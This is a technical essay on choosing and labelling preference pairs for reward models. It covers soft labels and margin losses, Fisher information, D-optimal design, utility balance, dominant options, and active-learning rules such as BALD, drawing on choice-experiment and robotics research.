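A soft label replaces "A won" with a target probability q. The push on the margin d becomes q − σ(d), which reaches zero at d = log(q / (1 − q)), so the margin has a finite target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates q by averaging several binary labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains to reproduce the vote shares instead of treating minority votes as noise.

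Using vote shares as labels leaves q at 1 for unanimous pairs, while label smoothing sets q slightly below 1 for every pair. With q = 0.9, the margin stops growing at 2.2. Zhu and colleagues use the model's own predictions to soften the labels as training goes on, which limits the influence of pairs that raters have compared only a few times.

A margin term makes small updates larger. It subtracts a number m from the model margin, so the loss becomes −log σ(d − m) and the push becomes 1 − σ(d − m). With m = 3, a pair at a model margin of 1 gets a push of 0.88 instead of 0.27. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) objects that the loss on this correctly ranked pair is then 2.13, which could drive the model away from a correct prediction. It instead multiplies the loss by the rated strength of the preference. But the push from a margin term still raises the model margin on that pair, so any harm would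 have to come through other pairs. A margin term alone doesn't prevent inflation, because its push never reaches zero either.

Wang and colleagues tested a margin term and soft labels on the tenth of their training pairs with the largest average model margins. With the ordinary loss, training loss on these pairs quickly fell toward zero while validation loss rose, and they concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. The margin term alone helped a little, soft labels helped more, and the combination was particularly effective. Based on the formulas, the combination may help because smoothing alone gives every pair the same stopping point, whereas adding m to that point gives pairs different but finite targets.

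Researchers disagree about which pairs should get the larger m. Wang and colleagues gave it to pairs that their models already separated widely, while *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives it to pairs whose responses the model represents and scores similarly. The *APLOT* reward model, trained on 40,000 pairs, scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary loss, a figure taken from an earlier paper. With the same base model and 80,000 pairs from the same collection, Xie and colleagues got 72.3% from a carefully tuned ordinary loss, so better tuning and more data might close most of the gap.

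When Li and colleagues added 20% label noise to a training set, their method averaged 76.2% on three test sets, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary loss. The improvement is somewhat surprising, since a method that increases the training update from hard pairs should also increase it from mislabeled ones.

Neither the margin term nor label smoothing works reliably. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, no version of the margin term beat the ordinary loss on both base models, and label smoothing lowered the average score by 2.3 points on one and 0.9 on the other. They attribute the drop to smoothing's weaker updates on all pairs, including those with subtle differences, where updates are already small. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a soft label and also found soft labels hard to use effectively, even though agreement is an unusually clean measure of preference strength.

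## How much one label can reveal, and the best degree of imbalance

Premise 2 can also be defended using Fisher information, which measures how strongly labels correct a reward model's margins when those margins drift from the true ones. On this defense, a label on an easy pair reveals little because its outcome was hardly in doubt. This is right if easy and close pairs differ only in how evenly raters split. But the responses in an easy pair often differ more, and a larger difference can make a label more informative.

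### The Fisher information of a label

Suppose the input features of a reward model's last layer are fixed and only the layer's weights w are learned. Let x be the features of response A minus those of response B, so that p = σ(w·x) when w is correct.

A label for A then pushes the weights by (1 − p)x, and a label for B pushes them by −px. These pushes average to zero, but their squares don't. The average square is the Fisher information of the label:

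p × (1 − p)²xxᵀ + (1 − p) × p²xxᵀ = p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

The outer product xxᵀ is a matrix containing the product of every two entries of x, so it shows which weights the pair tests and how strongly. The information in a dataset is the sum of the information in its labels. With many labels, the inverse of that sum gives the variances of the errors in the estimated weights, so doubling the information halves the variance. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this formula to the last layer of reward models. Because p is unknown before labeling, they substitute the current model's prediction and use the result to select pairs.

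If x stays the same, only p(1 − p) matters, and it peaks at p = 0.5. The last column of the table shows how many labels a project would need on a single pair to estimate that pair's margin with a standard error of 0.2.

| Choice probability p | p(1 − p) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 0.228 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 133 |
| 0.85 | 0.128 | 196 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 1,276 |

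The peak is broad. A pair on which raters split 65 to 35 is only 9% less informative than an evenly matched one, so a project gains little by looking for perfect ties. Informativeness falls steeply above p = 0.85.

On an easy pair, nearly all the information comes from the rare votes for the less popular response. With p = 0.98, these votes make up 2% of the labels and supply 98% of the information. The model already assigns high probability to the other labels, so each one barely changes it.

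Shen and colleagues compare an easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. This is true only if you already know which player is the champion. Fisher information has the same limitation, since it describes how well labels refine weights that are already about right. A model that can't yet predict which response people prefer in an easy pair can learn this from a single label, but Fisher information doesn't measure that gain.

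### How a composition gain can halve the information

With x held fixed, the information in a label is proportional to the rate at which two raters disagree, 2p(1 − p), so a project that removes disagreement by choosing easier pairs removes information at the same rate. (Disagreement caused by rater error is different, since it adds no information.)

In a dataset where half the pairs are easy (p = 0.98) and half are close (p = 0.65), expected agreement is 75% and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.124. If the share of easy pairs rises to 80%, expected agreement rises to 88% and the mean falls to 0.061. It would then take about 20,200 labels from the new mixture to get as much information as 10,000 labels from the old one.

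Close pairs supply 92% of the information in the original mixture. If the project had labeled 10,000 pairs once each, skipping the 5,000 easy ones would have lost only 8% of the information.

This is the algebra's strongest support for premise 2, but it assumes that easy and close pairs have feature differences of the same size. Information grows with the square of that difference, so an easy pair with p = 0.98 is as informative as a close pair with p = 0.65 if its feature difference is 3.4 times as large.

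### When larger differences are worth the lopsided vote

The assumption can't hold if there is only one thing to learn. Suppose responses differ only in how many correct facts they contain, and each extra fact adds 0.4 to the true margin. To estimate that 0.4, a developer has to choose how many more facts one response should contain than the other. With a difference of one fact, raters choose almost at random, so detecting their slight preference takes many labels. With a difference of 15 facts, nearly every rater picks the fuller response, whether a fact is worth 0.4 or 0.8.

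To find the best difference, write u for the margin. The information about the weight is x²p(1 − p), and since x is u divided by the weight, the developer should maximize

u² × p(1 − p), where p = σ(u).

The derivative is zero when u × tanh(u/2) = 2, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The solution is u = 2.40, which gives p = 0.917 and expected agreement of 85%.

| Extra facts | Margin u | Choice probability p | Expected agreement | Information, as share of maximum |
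|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 52% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 85% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 96% | 64% |
| 15 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 99.5% | 20% |

One label on a pair that differs by six facts gives about as much information as 11 labels on pairs that differ by one fact. Even a label on an easy pair, which differs by ten facts, is more informative than a label on a pair that differs by three.

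In the one-weight case, a pair with p = 0.98 provides 68% of the maximum information and a pair with p = 0.65 only 20%. Raising the share of easy pairs in the mixture from 50% to 80% therefore increases the average information by a third, rather than halving it as before. Agreement changes by the same amount in both cases, so an agreement rate can't be used to tell whether a dataset has become more or less informative.

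Researchers who design choice experiments worked this out long before anyone trained reward models. In these surveys, people choose between hypothetical options, such as a cheap slow journey and a fast expensive one, and the researchers estimate how much weight people give to each attribute. They usually use the binary logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a score computed from the attributes. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues minimized the variance of one estimated weight and found that the two options should differ in utility by 2.399, so that 91.7% of people choose the same one. They concluded that marginal choices, on which people would split about evenly, are not efficient, although the common advice at the time was to offer them.

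They tested the idea on staff at the University of Leeds, who chose between parking options that differed in annual cost, time spent searching for a space and walking time. In theory, the new questions should have doubled the precision of the estimates for searching and walking, the same gain as quadrupling the sample. After adjusting for the number of respondents, precision rose by 24% for searching, 47% for walking and 4% for cost.

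The researchers had to guess the weights before designing the questions, so some shortfall was likely. But answers to the new questions also seem to have been noisier. The estimated weights were only about a third as large as in the standard survey, as happens when choices depend less on the attributes. Toner and colleagues found this surprising because the options were further apart and should have been easier to choose between. They suggest that people may not have taken such extreme options seriously, or that the unrounded numbers caused the extra error.

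Later results were mixed. Sanko (2001), in *Guidelines for Stated Preference Experiment Design*, reports that in some follow-up work the method produced substantially worse models than a standard design. He also notes that the method depends heavily on prior knowledge. In one example, the standard questions could locate the value people put on a minute of travel time from 0.75 to 4, while the optimized questions concentrated on the range from 1.63 to 2.51. If the true value had been outside this range, the optimized survey would have failed. A developer who selects preference pairs has a similar problem, because aiming for a particular p requires knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

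### With more to learn, the best pairs are closer

A reward model has many weights, and a set of comparisons could provide a lot of information about one of them and none about the others. D-optimal design is a standard way to prevent this. It involves choosing the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the total Fisher information, which minimizes the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

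Suppose there are two weights, one for accuracy and one for brevity, and each of 100 labels provides 0.2 units of information about one of them. If every label tests accuracy, the determinant of the information matrix is 20 × 0 = 0. Splitting the labels 90 to 10 gives 18 × 2 = 36, and splitting them evenly gives 10 × 10 = 100. By this standard, thousands of pairs that all compare a refusal with a harmful answer are of limited use, however different the two responses are, because they test much the same combination of weights.

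Barbara Kanninen derived D-optimal choice experiments in a paper for the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop on valuing environmental goods. Her designs have K attributes, each with its own weight. All but one have a limited range, and she sets them to opposite extremes in the two options, in patterns that keep the attributes uncorrelated. The last attribute, typically price, is free to vary, and the researcher uses it to set the margin u. If every question has the same size of margin, the determinant is proportional to

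u² × [p(1 − p)]^K.

Each of the K weights contributes a factor p(1 − p), but u² appears only once because only one attribute is free to widen the margin. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

u × tanh(u/2) = 2/K.

| Weights to learn (K) | Best choice probability p | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 56% |
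| 100 | 0.55 | 50.5% |

Kanninen solved the problem numerically and got 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67 for two, four and eight attributes, the same values the formula gives. She also gives 0.82 for a one-attribute model, but that model includes a constant, so it has two quantities to estimate.

The best p falls toward one half as K grows because there are more trade-offs to learn about, such as how much accuracy people would give up for better coverage. There are K − 1 trade-offs, and with the attributes at their extremes, the information a label gives about each is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. A label also gives information about the overall scale of the reward, meaning how consistently people follow their preferences. That information is u²p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.917, but there is only one scale, so the trade-offs dominate as K grows.

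The last layer of a reward model can have thousands of weights, in which case the formula would recommend pairs on which raters agree barely more often than chance. Following that recommendation would be a mistake because D-optimality treats every weight as equally important, including weights on features unrelated to what people prefer. If a few features account for most preferences, K should be closer to the number of those features, which nobody knows for a real reward model. The table therefore shows only that a model needs more close pairs when it has more kinds of trade-offs left to learn.

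The design also requires close pairs whose responses differ substantially. Two responses can have similar rewards because they are nearly identical or because their differences offset each other. Both kinds of pair may have p = 0.5, but if the feature differences in the second are ten times as large, it provides 100 times as much information. The wedding-dress summaries are of the second kind, because raters had to weigh accuracy against coverage. Two samples that differed only in wording would probably have produced a similar split but revealed much less about that trade-off.

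Developers have no single attribute, like price, that they can adjust until raters split as intended. Even with such an attribute, the intended split can be hard to reach. Kanninen describes a survey in which 60 birdwatchers each made eight choices between sites, while the researchers adjusted the entrance fees as answers came in. The estimates became more precise on average, but for some pairs even the highest reasonable fee didn't produce the target split.

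### The case for utility balance and its limit

In choice research, a question has utility balance when its options are about equally attractive. Huber and Zwerina (1996) made the best-known case for it in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*. Researchers had traditionally designed surveys by assuming that all preference weights were zero, as if they knew nothing about what people prefer. Huber and Zwerina instead used rough prior estimates of the weights to make the options in each question more similar in appeal. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the prior estimates were badly wrong.

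These results conflict with the 0.917 rule less than they seem to. Huber and Zwerina traded balance off against other goals, such as keeping the attributes uncorrelated. They also had several weights to estimate, which favors closer pairs, and they started from designs in which many questions were very lopsided. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report that the number of balanced pairs in one of these designs rose from none to 11 out of 15, and they consider it appropriate that the other four remained unbalanced.

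Perfect balance would have made estimation impossible. If the true margin is zero on every pair, the labels are consistent with the correct weights, with weights twice as large, and with weights of zero, which would make all responses equally good. In the matrix, the information about scale is the sum of u²p(1 − p) over all labels, which is zero if every u is zero. Kanninen ran into this problem when she looked for the best design to estimate how much people would pay for an improvement. The theoretical optimum put every question exactly at the point of indifference, so no one could have estimated the model from the answers.

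A reward model trained only on evenly matched pairs would have the same difficulty. Such pairs also don't limit score inflation, because two equal scores stay equal when doubled. The pairs that limit it best have a clear favorite but also a substantial minority of labels favoring the other response.

The best degree of balance also depends on how accurately people answer. Hauser and Toubia prove that, for choices between two options, the most efficient questions become more balanced as response errors shrink. The margin u is the difference in quality between two responses relative to the noise in people's choices. If the noise halves, the same pair has twice the margin, so the best pair has half the difference in quality. A project with careful experts can therefore use closer pairs than one with hurried raters and get the same split of labels.

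Balance is less useful when people rate how much they prefer one option. Their ratings can vary even if they all prefer the same option, so a wide gap between the options doesn't suppress information as it does in a plain choice. Hauser and Toubia studied a popular commercial method that made each rating question as balanced as possible. In their simulations, it was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set of questions with uncorrelated attributes. This suggests that strength ratings in preference data are most useful on easy pairs, where the choice alone reveals the least, provided raters use the scale consistently.

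None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that close pairs are harder to judge. Kanninen cites an experiment in which people had trouble identifying their favorite when two options were similarly attractive but very different from each other, and these are the pairs that score highest under the formula. Hauser and Toubia cite researchers who suggest that people take more time over balanced questions and make fewer mistakes, but in Hauser and Toubia's own data on laptop bags, estimated response error was 16% higher for the balanced rating questions than for the fixed ones. This is only one survey, and it used ratings instead of choices, but it doesn't support the idea that people answer balanced questions more accurately.

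### Pairs in which one response is better on every count

The opposite extreme is a dominant option, one that is at least as good as the alternative on every attribute. If one route is faster and cheaper, choosing it doesn't show how much a person would pay to save ten minutes. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, calculate that if two routes differ only in time and cost, with four possible levels of each, 72% of all possible survey questions contain a dominant option. With four attributes instead of two, the share falls to 30%.

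Two freely written responses differ in many ways, so one is rarely better in all of them. Developers can still create pairs in which one response is better in every way they differ, for example by inserting a mistake into a good answer and using the damaged copy as the rejected response.

The Fisher information formula overestimates how much a choice reveals when one option dominates the other. Suppose two routes take equally long, one costs a dollar more, and a dollar is worth 1.2 units of utility. Under the formula's assumptions, 77% of people will choose the cheaper route. In reality nearly everyone will, because there is no reason to choose the other. These choices also distort the fitted model, which can match a nearly unanimous result only by giving a dollar much more weight.

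Bliemer and colleagues simulated 2,500 people who each made eight choices and always took a dominant option when there was one. The true weights were −0.2 per minute of travel and −1.2 per dollar. When 68% of the questions contained a dominant option, the estimates were −0.374 and −2.140, nearly twice the true values. Without dominant options, they were −0.196 and −1.187. When every question had a dominant option, the software couldn't estimate the weights at all.

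The ratio between the two weights was much less affected, implying that an hour was worth $10.49 instead of the true $10. Dominant options mostly inflated the scale, as unanimous labels do in a reward model. This happened because the researchers programmed the simulated people to answer these questions more consistently than the logit model allows. If the simulated people had followed the model exactly, dominant options would have been inefficient but would not have biased the estimates.

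Real people were nearly as consistent. Bliemer and colleagues gave 360 people 16 choices each, and only 75 of the 5,760 choices (1.3%) were for an option that was worse in every respect. Those few choices made it possible to estimate weights even from the version of the survey in which every question had a dominant option. That version gave estimates of −0.385 for time and −2.660 for cost, compared with −0.143 and −1.170 from the version with no dominant options. Its estimates were also far less precise, although both versions collected 1,440 choices.

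The researchers conclude that questions with a dominant option contain some information, and that analysts should keep them but use a model that allows for more consistent choices when one option dominates. However, the estimates from the version with only dominant-option questions depended on about 22 choices that were probably mistakes or protests. Those choices may contain some information, since people could be more likely to slip when the options differ only a little, but they are a poor basis for estimating what people value.

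The essays that differ by one spelling mistake show how the same problem can affect a reward model. Suppose raters split about evenly between one essay and a different essay on the same subject, whether or not the first essay contains the mistake. In the Bradley-Terry model, the clean and misspelled copies of the first essay must then have almost the same reward. But when raters compare the two copies directly, nearly all of them choose the clean one, which implies a large difference, so no set of rewards fits both results. Adding many such pairs will raise a project's agreement rate, but it may also teach the reward model that one spelling mistake outweighs real differences in content.

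A pair can be easy without having a dominant response. If one answer is much more accurate but slightly too long, most raters will choose it, and their choice shows that the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra length. Bliemer and colleagues designed a survey to be as informative as possible while excluding dominant options. Their model predicted majorities of 65% to 93%, with an average of 78%, close to the 82% that the formula gives for two weights. Even the question with a 93% majority involved a trade-off between attributes.

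## Choosing pairs the model cannot predict but the rater can answer

Fisher information measures how well labels refine a reward model that is already roughly correct. Early in training, a model may still misrank easy pairs. Information gain, a related measure that also applies at that stage, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward, in bits, from one more label. Pairs the model can already predict add little by this measure, but easy pairs it can't yet predict can be the most informative, which premise 2 does not account for.

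### Information gain in bits

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a rater picks response A with probability p, the uncertainty of the choice, called its entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.93 bits at p = 0.65 and 0.14 bits at p = 0.98. Before a pair gets its label, several rewards may still be possible, and each implies its own p. The information gain from the label is

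information gain = H(average p) − average H(p),

where both averages run over the possible rewards, weighted by their probability. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the label. The second is the rater's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the choice would be even to someone who knew the true reward. In a project with many raters, this second term includes differences in taste between them.

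Suppose people care more about either accuracy or brevity, and the labels so far make the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Pair | p if accuracy matters more | p if brevity matters more | Model's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate and shorter | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| A and B differ only in wording | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
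| A is slightly more accurate, B slightly shorter | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| A is much more accurate, B much shorter | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The first pair is useless because both hypotheses predict the same choice, and the second because the choice is a coin toss under both. The last pair is easy for the rater whichever hypothesis is true, but the model can't predict the answer. A single label for A on that pair raises the probability that accuracy matters more from 50% to 95%. With pairs like the third, reaching the same confidence takes a lead of five votes, or about 15 labels on average.

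Two raters would agree 90.5% of the time on the fourth pair and 54.5% on the third. Replacing a pair like the third with one like the fourth would therefore raise a project's agreement and yield about 11 times as much information from the label. Under the simple form of the argument, this change would count as a loss of training signal.

The advantage doesn't last. A second label on the last pair adds only 0.17 bits on average, because after the first label the model can usually predict the answer. Once the model has the large differences right, close pairs become more informative. Suppose the model is unsure only whether each margin is half a unit above or below its estimate. A label on a pair whose true margin is either 3.5 or 4.5 then yields 0.003 bits, while a label on a pair whose margin is either −0.5 or 0.5 yields 0.044 bits, about 14 times as much. When uncertainty is this small,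 information gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of the estimated margin, so it ranks pairs much as Fisher information does.

### Why volume removal can select identical options

Robots can also learn a reward by showing a user two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. The robot uses each choice to update its estimate of how the user weighs qualities such as speed and distance from obstacles. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that volume removal, a popular method for choosing which pairs to show, accounts for the model's uncertainty but not the user's.

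Volume removal starts with a set of possible rewards, each with a weight equal to its probability. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a user with that reward would have given the answer. The weight that disappears is the volume removed, and the method picks the question that removes the most on average. If p̄ is the average probability of choosing the first of two options, that answer removes 1 − p̄ of the weight and the other answer removes p̄. The expected volume removed is therefore

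p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

This is never more than 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when p̄ = 0.5. Two identical options have p = 0.5 under every possible reward, so no question scores higher. The answer halves every weight, which counts as removing half the volume. But when the method rescales the weights to add up to 1, all of them return to their old values, and the robot has learned nothing. With K identical options, the score is 1 − 1/K, again the maximum. (The printed proof averages the squares of the choice probabilities, whereas the method's formula squares their average, but identical options reach the maximum either way.)

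Bıyık and colleagues then compare two questions. In the first, the options are equally attractive whatever the user's reward. In the second, the user would almost certainly choose one option under half of the possible rewards and the other option under the rest. Volume removal gives both questions the same top score. Information gain is zero for the first question and almost one bit for the second, and one bit is the most that a choice between two options can provide.

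Near-identical options cause a similar problem. If a robot's model starts with every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely to be the user's favorite, volume removal may select 4.9 and 5.1 for the user to compare. Assuming users prefer whichever speed is closer to their favorite, a perfect answer would cut the range in half, but no one can see the difference between those two speeds. Comparing 2.5 and 7.5 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer with confidence.

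Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier robot studies. The researchers think this is because the search for the best question usually stops at a good but imperfect one, so it rarely reaches the useless optimum.

### Simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car near another car, tossing an object into a basket and moving a robot arm past an obstacle. For each task they created 100 simulated users with random preferences, whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods picked questions from the same 500,000 random candidates. Information gain recovered the users' preferences from fewer questions on all four tasks.

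The simulated users also picked the lower-reward option less often when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal, especially early on. But they made only slightly fewer of these errors with information gain than with random questions. Most of the gap between information gain and volume removal therefore arose because the questions chosen by volume removal were unusually hard.

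Adding an "about equal" button helped volume removal, because identical options no longer got the top score, but information gain still learned faster. In three of the four tasks, using the "about equal" answers also led to faster learning than discarding them, which supports the earlier point that dropping ties loses information.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each participant first ranked the task's features, to encourage consistent choices, then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

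Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal also more often gave them options they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing. After those two tasks, participants saw one behavior optimized for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

The groups were small. The study also didn't test random questions, so it shows that information gain beats volume removal but not that it beats choosing questions at random. The setting was simpler than a language model project, because the reward in each task depended on a few features the researchers had chosen, and each robot learned from one person, so disagreement between raters couldn't add to the second term.

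The method can also penalize questions for what they require, such as the rater's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract this penalty from the information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should ask about the large trade-off in the table above, which yields 0.71 bits, but not about the small one, which yields 0.07.

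Like most such methods, theirs picks each question without planning later ones. The 2019 paper states a guarantee that this shortcut comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. However, the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), states that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a mathematical property the guarantee requires when each question depends on earlier answers. The evidence that the shortcut works is therefore experimental.

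### Selection rules for language models

Methods for choosing pairs for a reward model follow the same cycle, known as active learning. Developers train a model on the labels they have, use it to score a large pool of unlabeled pairs, send the highest-scoring pairs to raters, and retrain. The methods differ mainly in how they score pairs.

An early rule for choosing pairs used disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random values or see different samples of the data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots by having people compare pairs of short clips. They selected the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it led to worse performance than random selection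 on some tasks.

Shen and colleagues describe several other rules. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted choice probability is closest to 0.5. Maximum difference does the opposite and picks the pairs with the largest model margins. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) picks the pairs with the highest information gain. It needs a model with a range of possible rewards instead of a single best estimate, and an ensemble can approximate that range.

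The table shows how the rules differ on the four example pairs. It assumes an ensemble of two models, one for each hypothesis. Entropy and information gain are in bits, maximum difference uses the average model margin, and ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities.

| Pair | Entropy sampling | Maximum difference | Ensemble disagreement | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
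| A better on both counts | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the wording differs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small trade-off | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Large trade-off | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Entropy sampling gives the last three pairs the same score. Like volume removal, it can't distinguish a prediction of 0.5 that comes from the model lacking information from one that comes from people being split. Maximum difference picks the one pair in the table whose label everyone can predict. That is somewhat justified if the aim is to find very good responses instead of learning to rank all of them.

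Ensemble disagreement ranks these pairs in the same order as BALD. The mixed results in 2017 may therefore be due less to choosing pairs by disagreement than to using a few similar networks, which may not represent the range of still-possible rewards well.

D-optimal selection, which maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information, also separates the second pair from the fourth if the model represents the two rewordings as nearly the same and the responses in the trade-off as very different. Shen and colleagues test one version that considers only the new batch of pairs and another that adds the information from labels already collected. The second version is closely related to BALD. If the distribution over the last-layer weights is normal, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so choosing the pairs that reduce entropy most amounts to D-optimal selection.

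Projects send pairs to raters in batches. The 100 pairs with the highest individual scores may all test the same trade-off, so that the first few labels make the rest redundant. A variant called BatchBALD addresses this by scoring the information in the whole batch. D-optimal selection avoids such redundancy automatically.

None of these rules can detect a gap in the model's knowledge when its features barely distinguish the two responses. The working program and its copy with one fatal bug are an easy pair for raters, but if a model represents them almost identically, it will predict a probability near 0.5 whatever its last-layer weights are, as it would for two rewordings of the same answer. BALD and D-optimal selection will therefore skip the pair if developers apply them only to that layer. Many labels on such pairs could still teach the model to distinguish the programs by changing its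 earlier layers.

### Eight rules on the same pools of pairs

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used published reward models instead of human raters, which kept the cost down and provided a reference reward to test against. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, used a rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs, and retrained a small network that took fixed numerical representations of the responses as input. They then tested how well the network ranked 500 responses to each new prompt, and measured the reference reward of the response it ranked highest.

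The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures and varied least between repeated runs. The other rules, including entropy sampling, maximum difference and BatchBALD, produced unstable results. BatchBALD targets information gain more directly than D-optimal selection does, so its weaker results suggest that a good estimate of uncertainty matters as much as the right formula. Shen and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to D-optimal selection treating the earlier layers as fixed, while BatchBALD has to account for uncertainty about the whole network.

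Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules, presumably because the model's predictions were more up to date each time it chose pairs. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequently updating a small network like this one takes few resources compared with collecting human labels.

Another experiment allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Every rule became more efficient, and entropy sampling improved most. A possible reason is that equally scored responses to the same prompt are often alike, while equally scored responses to different prompts can differ greatly, which makes comparing them more informative. The reward models in the experiment could score any response, but it isn't clear that people could reliably judge, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good apology.

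Using reward models as raters also favors close pairs more generally, because a reward model scores a close pair as easily as any other, while a person may find it slow or tiring to judge. The results are therefore better evidence of how much information the labels carry than of how much work it takes to get them from people.

### Selecting pairs before any labels arrive

All the rules so far, except some versions of D-optimal selection, need a partly trained reward model. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) compute a D-optimal selection in advance from the responses' features alone. Developers can then send out all the questions at once, without waiting for answers and retraining.

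Mukherjee and colleagues give an example where all but one of the available questions test the same features. If there are 1,000 questions, random selection will use the exceptional one about once in 1,000 labels, so the model learns almost nothing about the feature that only this question tests. A D-optimal selection would devote half the labels to that question. They also prove that a project with d features needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, regardless of the size of the pool. For ten features, that is 55 questions.

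Selection in advance can't depend on p, which is not yet known. Instead, it favors pairs with large and varied feature differences. Some of these pairs will be easy for raters, but including them does little harm at this stage because an untrained model can't predict even the easy pairs.

### Stopping once the winner is clear

Both BALD and D-optimal selection try to learn the reward as precisely as possible. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a project may only need to know which response in each pair people prefer. For every pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the true margin, and their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

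width − |estimated margin|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. A positive value means that the interval includes zero, so the preferred response is still in doubt.

A pair with an estimated margin of 4 and a width of 3 has a value of −1, because the margin is almost certainly positive. A pair with a margin of 0.5 and a width of 1 has a value of 0.5, so it comes first even though its interval is narrower than the first pair's. A pair with a margin of 0.1 and a width of 0.05 has a value of −0.05. Entropy sampling would pick this pair because its predicted probability is closest to 0.5, but the existing labels already make clear which response people prefer.

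Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels in theory. Suppose each of 100 pairs tests a different weight, and 99 of them have a true margin of 1 while the last has a true margin of 0.1. A rule that always picks the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many labels as the pair with the smallest margin needs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that takes 10,000 labels, compared with 200 for Zhao and Jun's rule.

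Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's conversations by training only the last layer of a reward model, adding 50 labels at a time and repeating the experiment 50 times. Models trained on pairs chosen by the rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen by five alternatives, including random selection. Among the alternatives, D-optimal selection did well at first and then slowed down, while entropy sampling started slowly and almost caught up with the new rule by the end. Information gain would predict this pattern, since a new model first needs to learn about many different features and later needs to settle the close calls. Zhao and Jun instead attribute the slowdown to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels, but the version they define depends on the current model's predictions and therefore on earlier labels.

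The reward models were also tested on a practical task, choosing the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen responses, and the new rule did better than all five alternatives. However, its lead over D-optimal selection was smaller than its lead over some others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A separate experiment with artificial data shows a risk of concentrating on close pairs. Zhao and Jun created 60 pairs with margins of 0.61 to 1.00, each testing a different combination of weights, and 40 pairs with margins of 0.045 to 0.09 that nearly all tested the same combination. They call the first group easy, although raters would favor the better response only 65% to 73% of the time. Entropy sampling used most of its labels on the second group and left the model unsure about many pairs in the first. By the end, it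 had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. The researchers created this problem by making the closest pairs so alike, but real pools may have similar problems, for example if most of the close pairs are rewordings of the same few answers.

Their own rule has a related weakness, because the theory behind it assumes that no pair is exactly tied. The number of labels a pair needs grows with the inverse square of its margin. If raters split evenly, as they did 11 to 11 over the two road trip summaries, the interval will keep including zero no matter how many labels the pair gets. A project that can ask many people about the same pair would need to limit the labels per pair, or the pairs on which people have no shared preference would use up the available labels.

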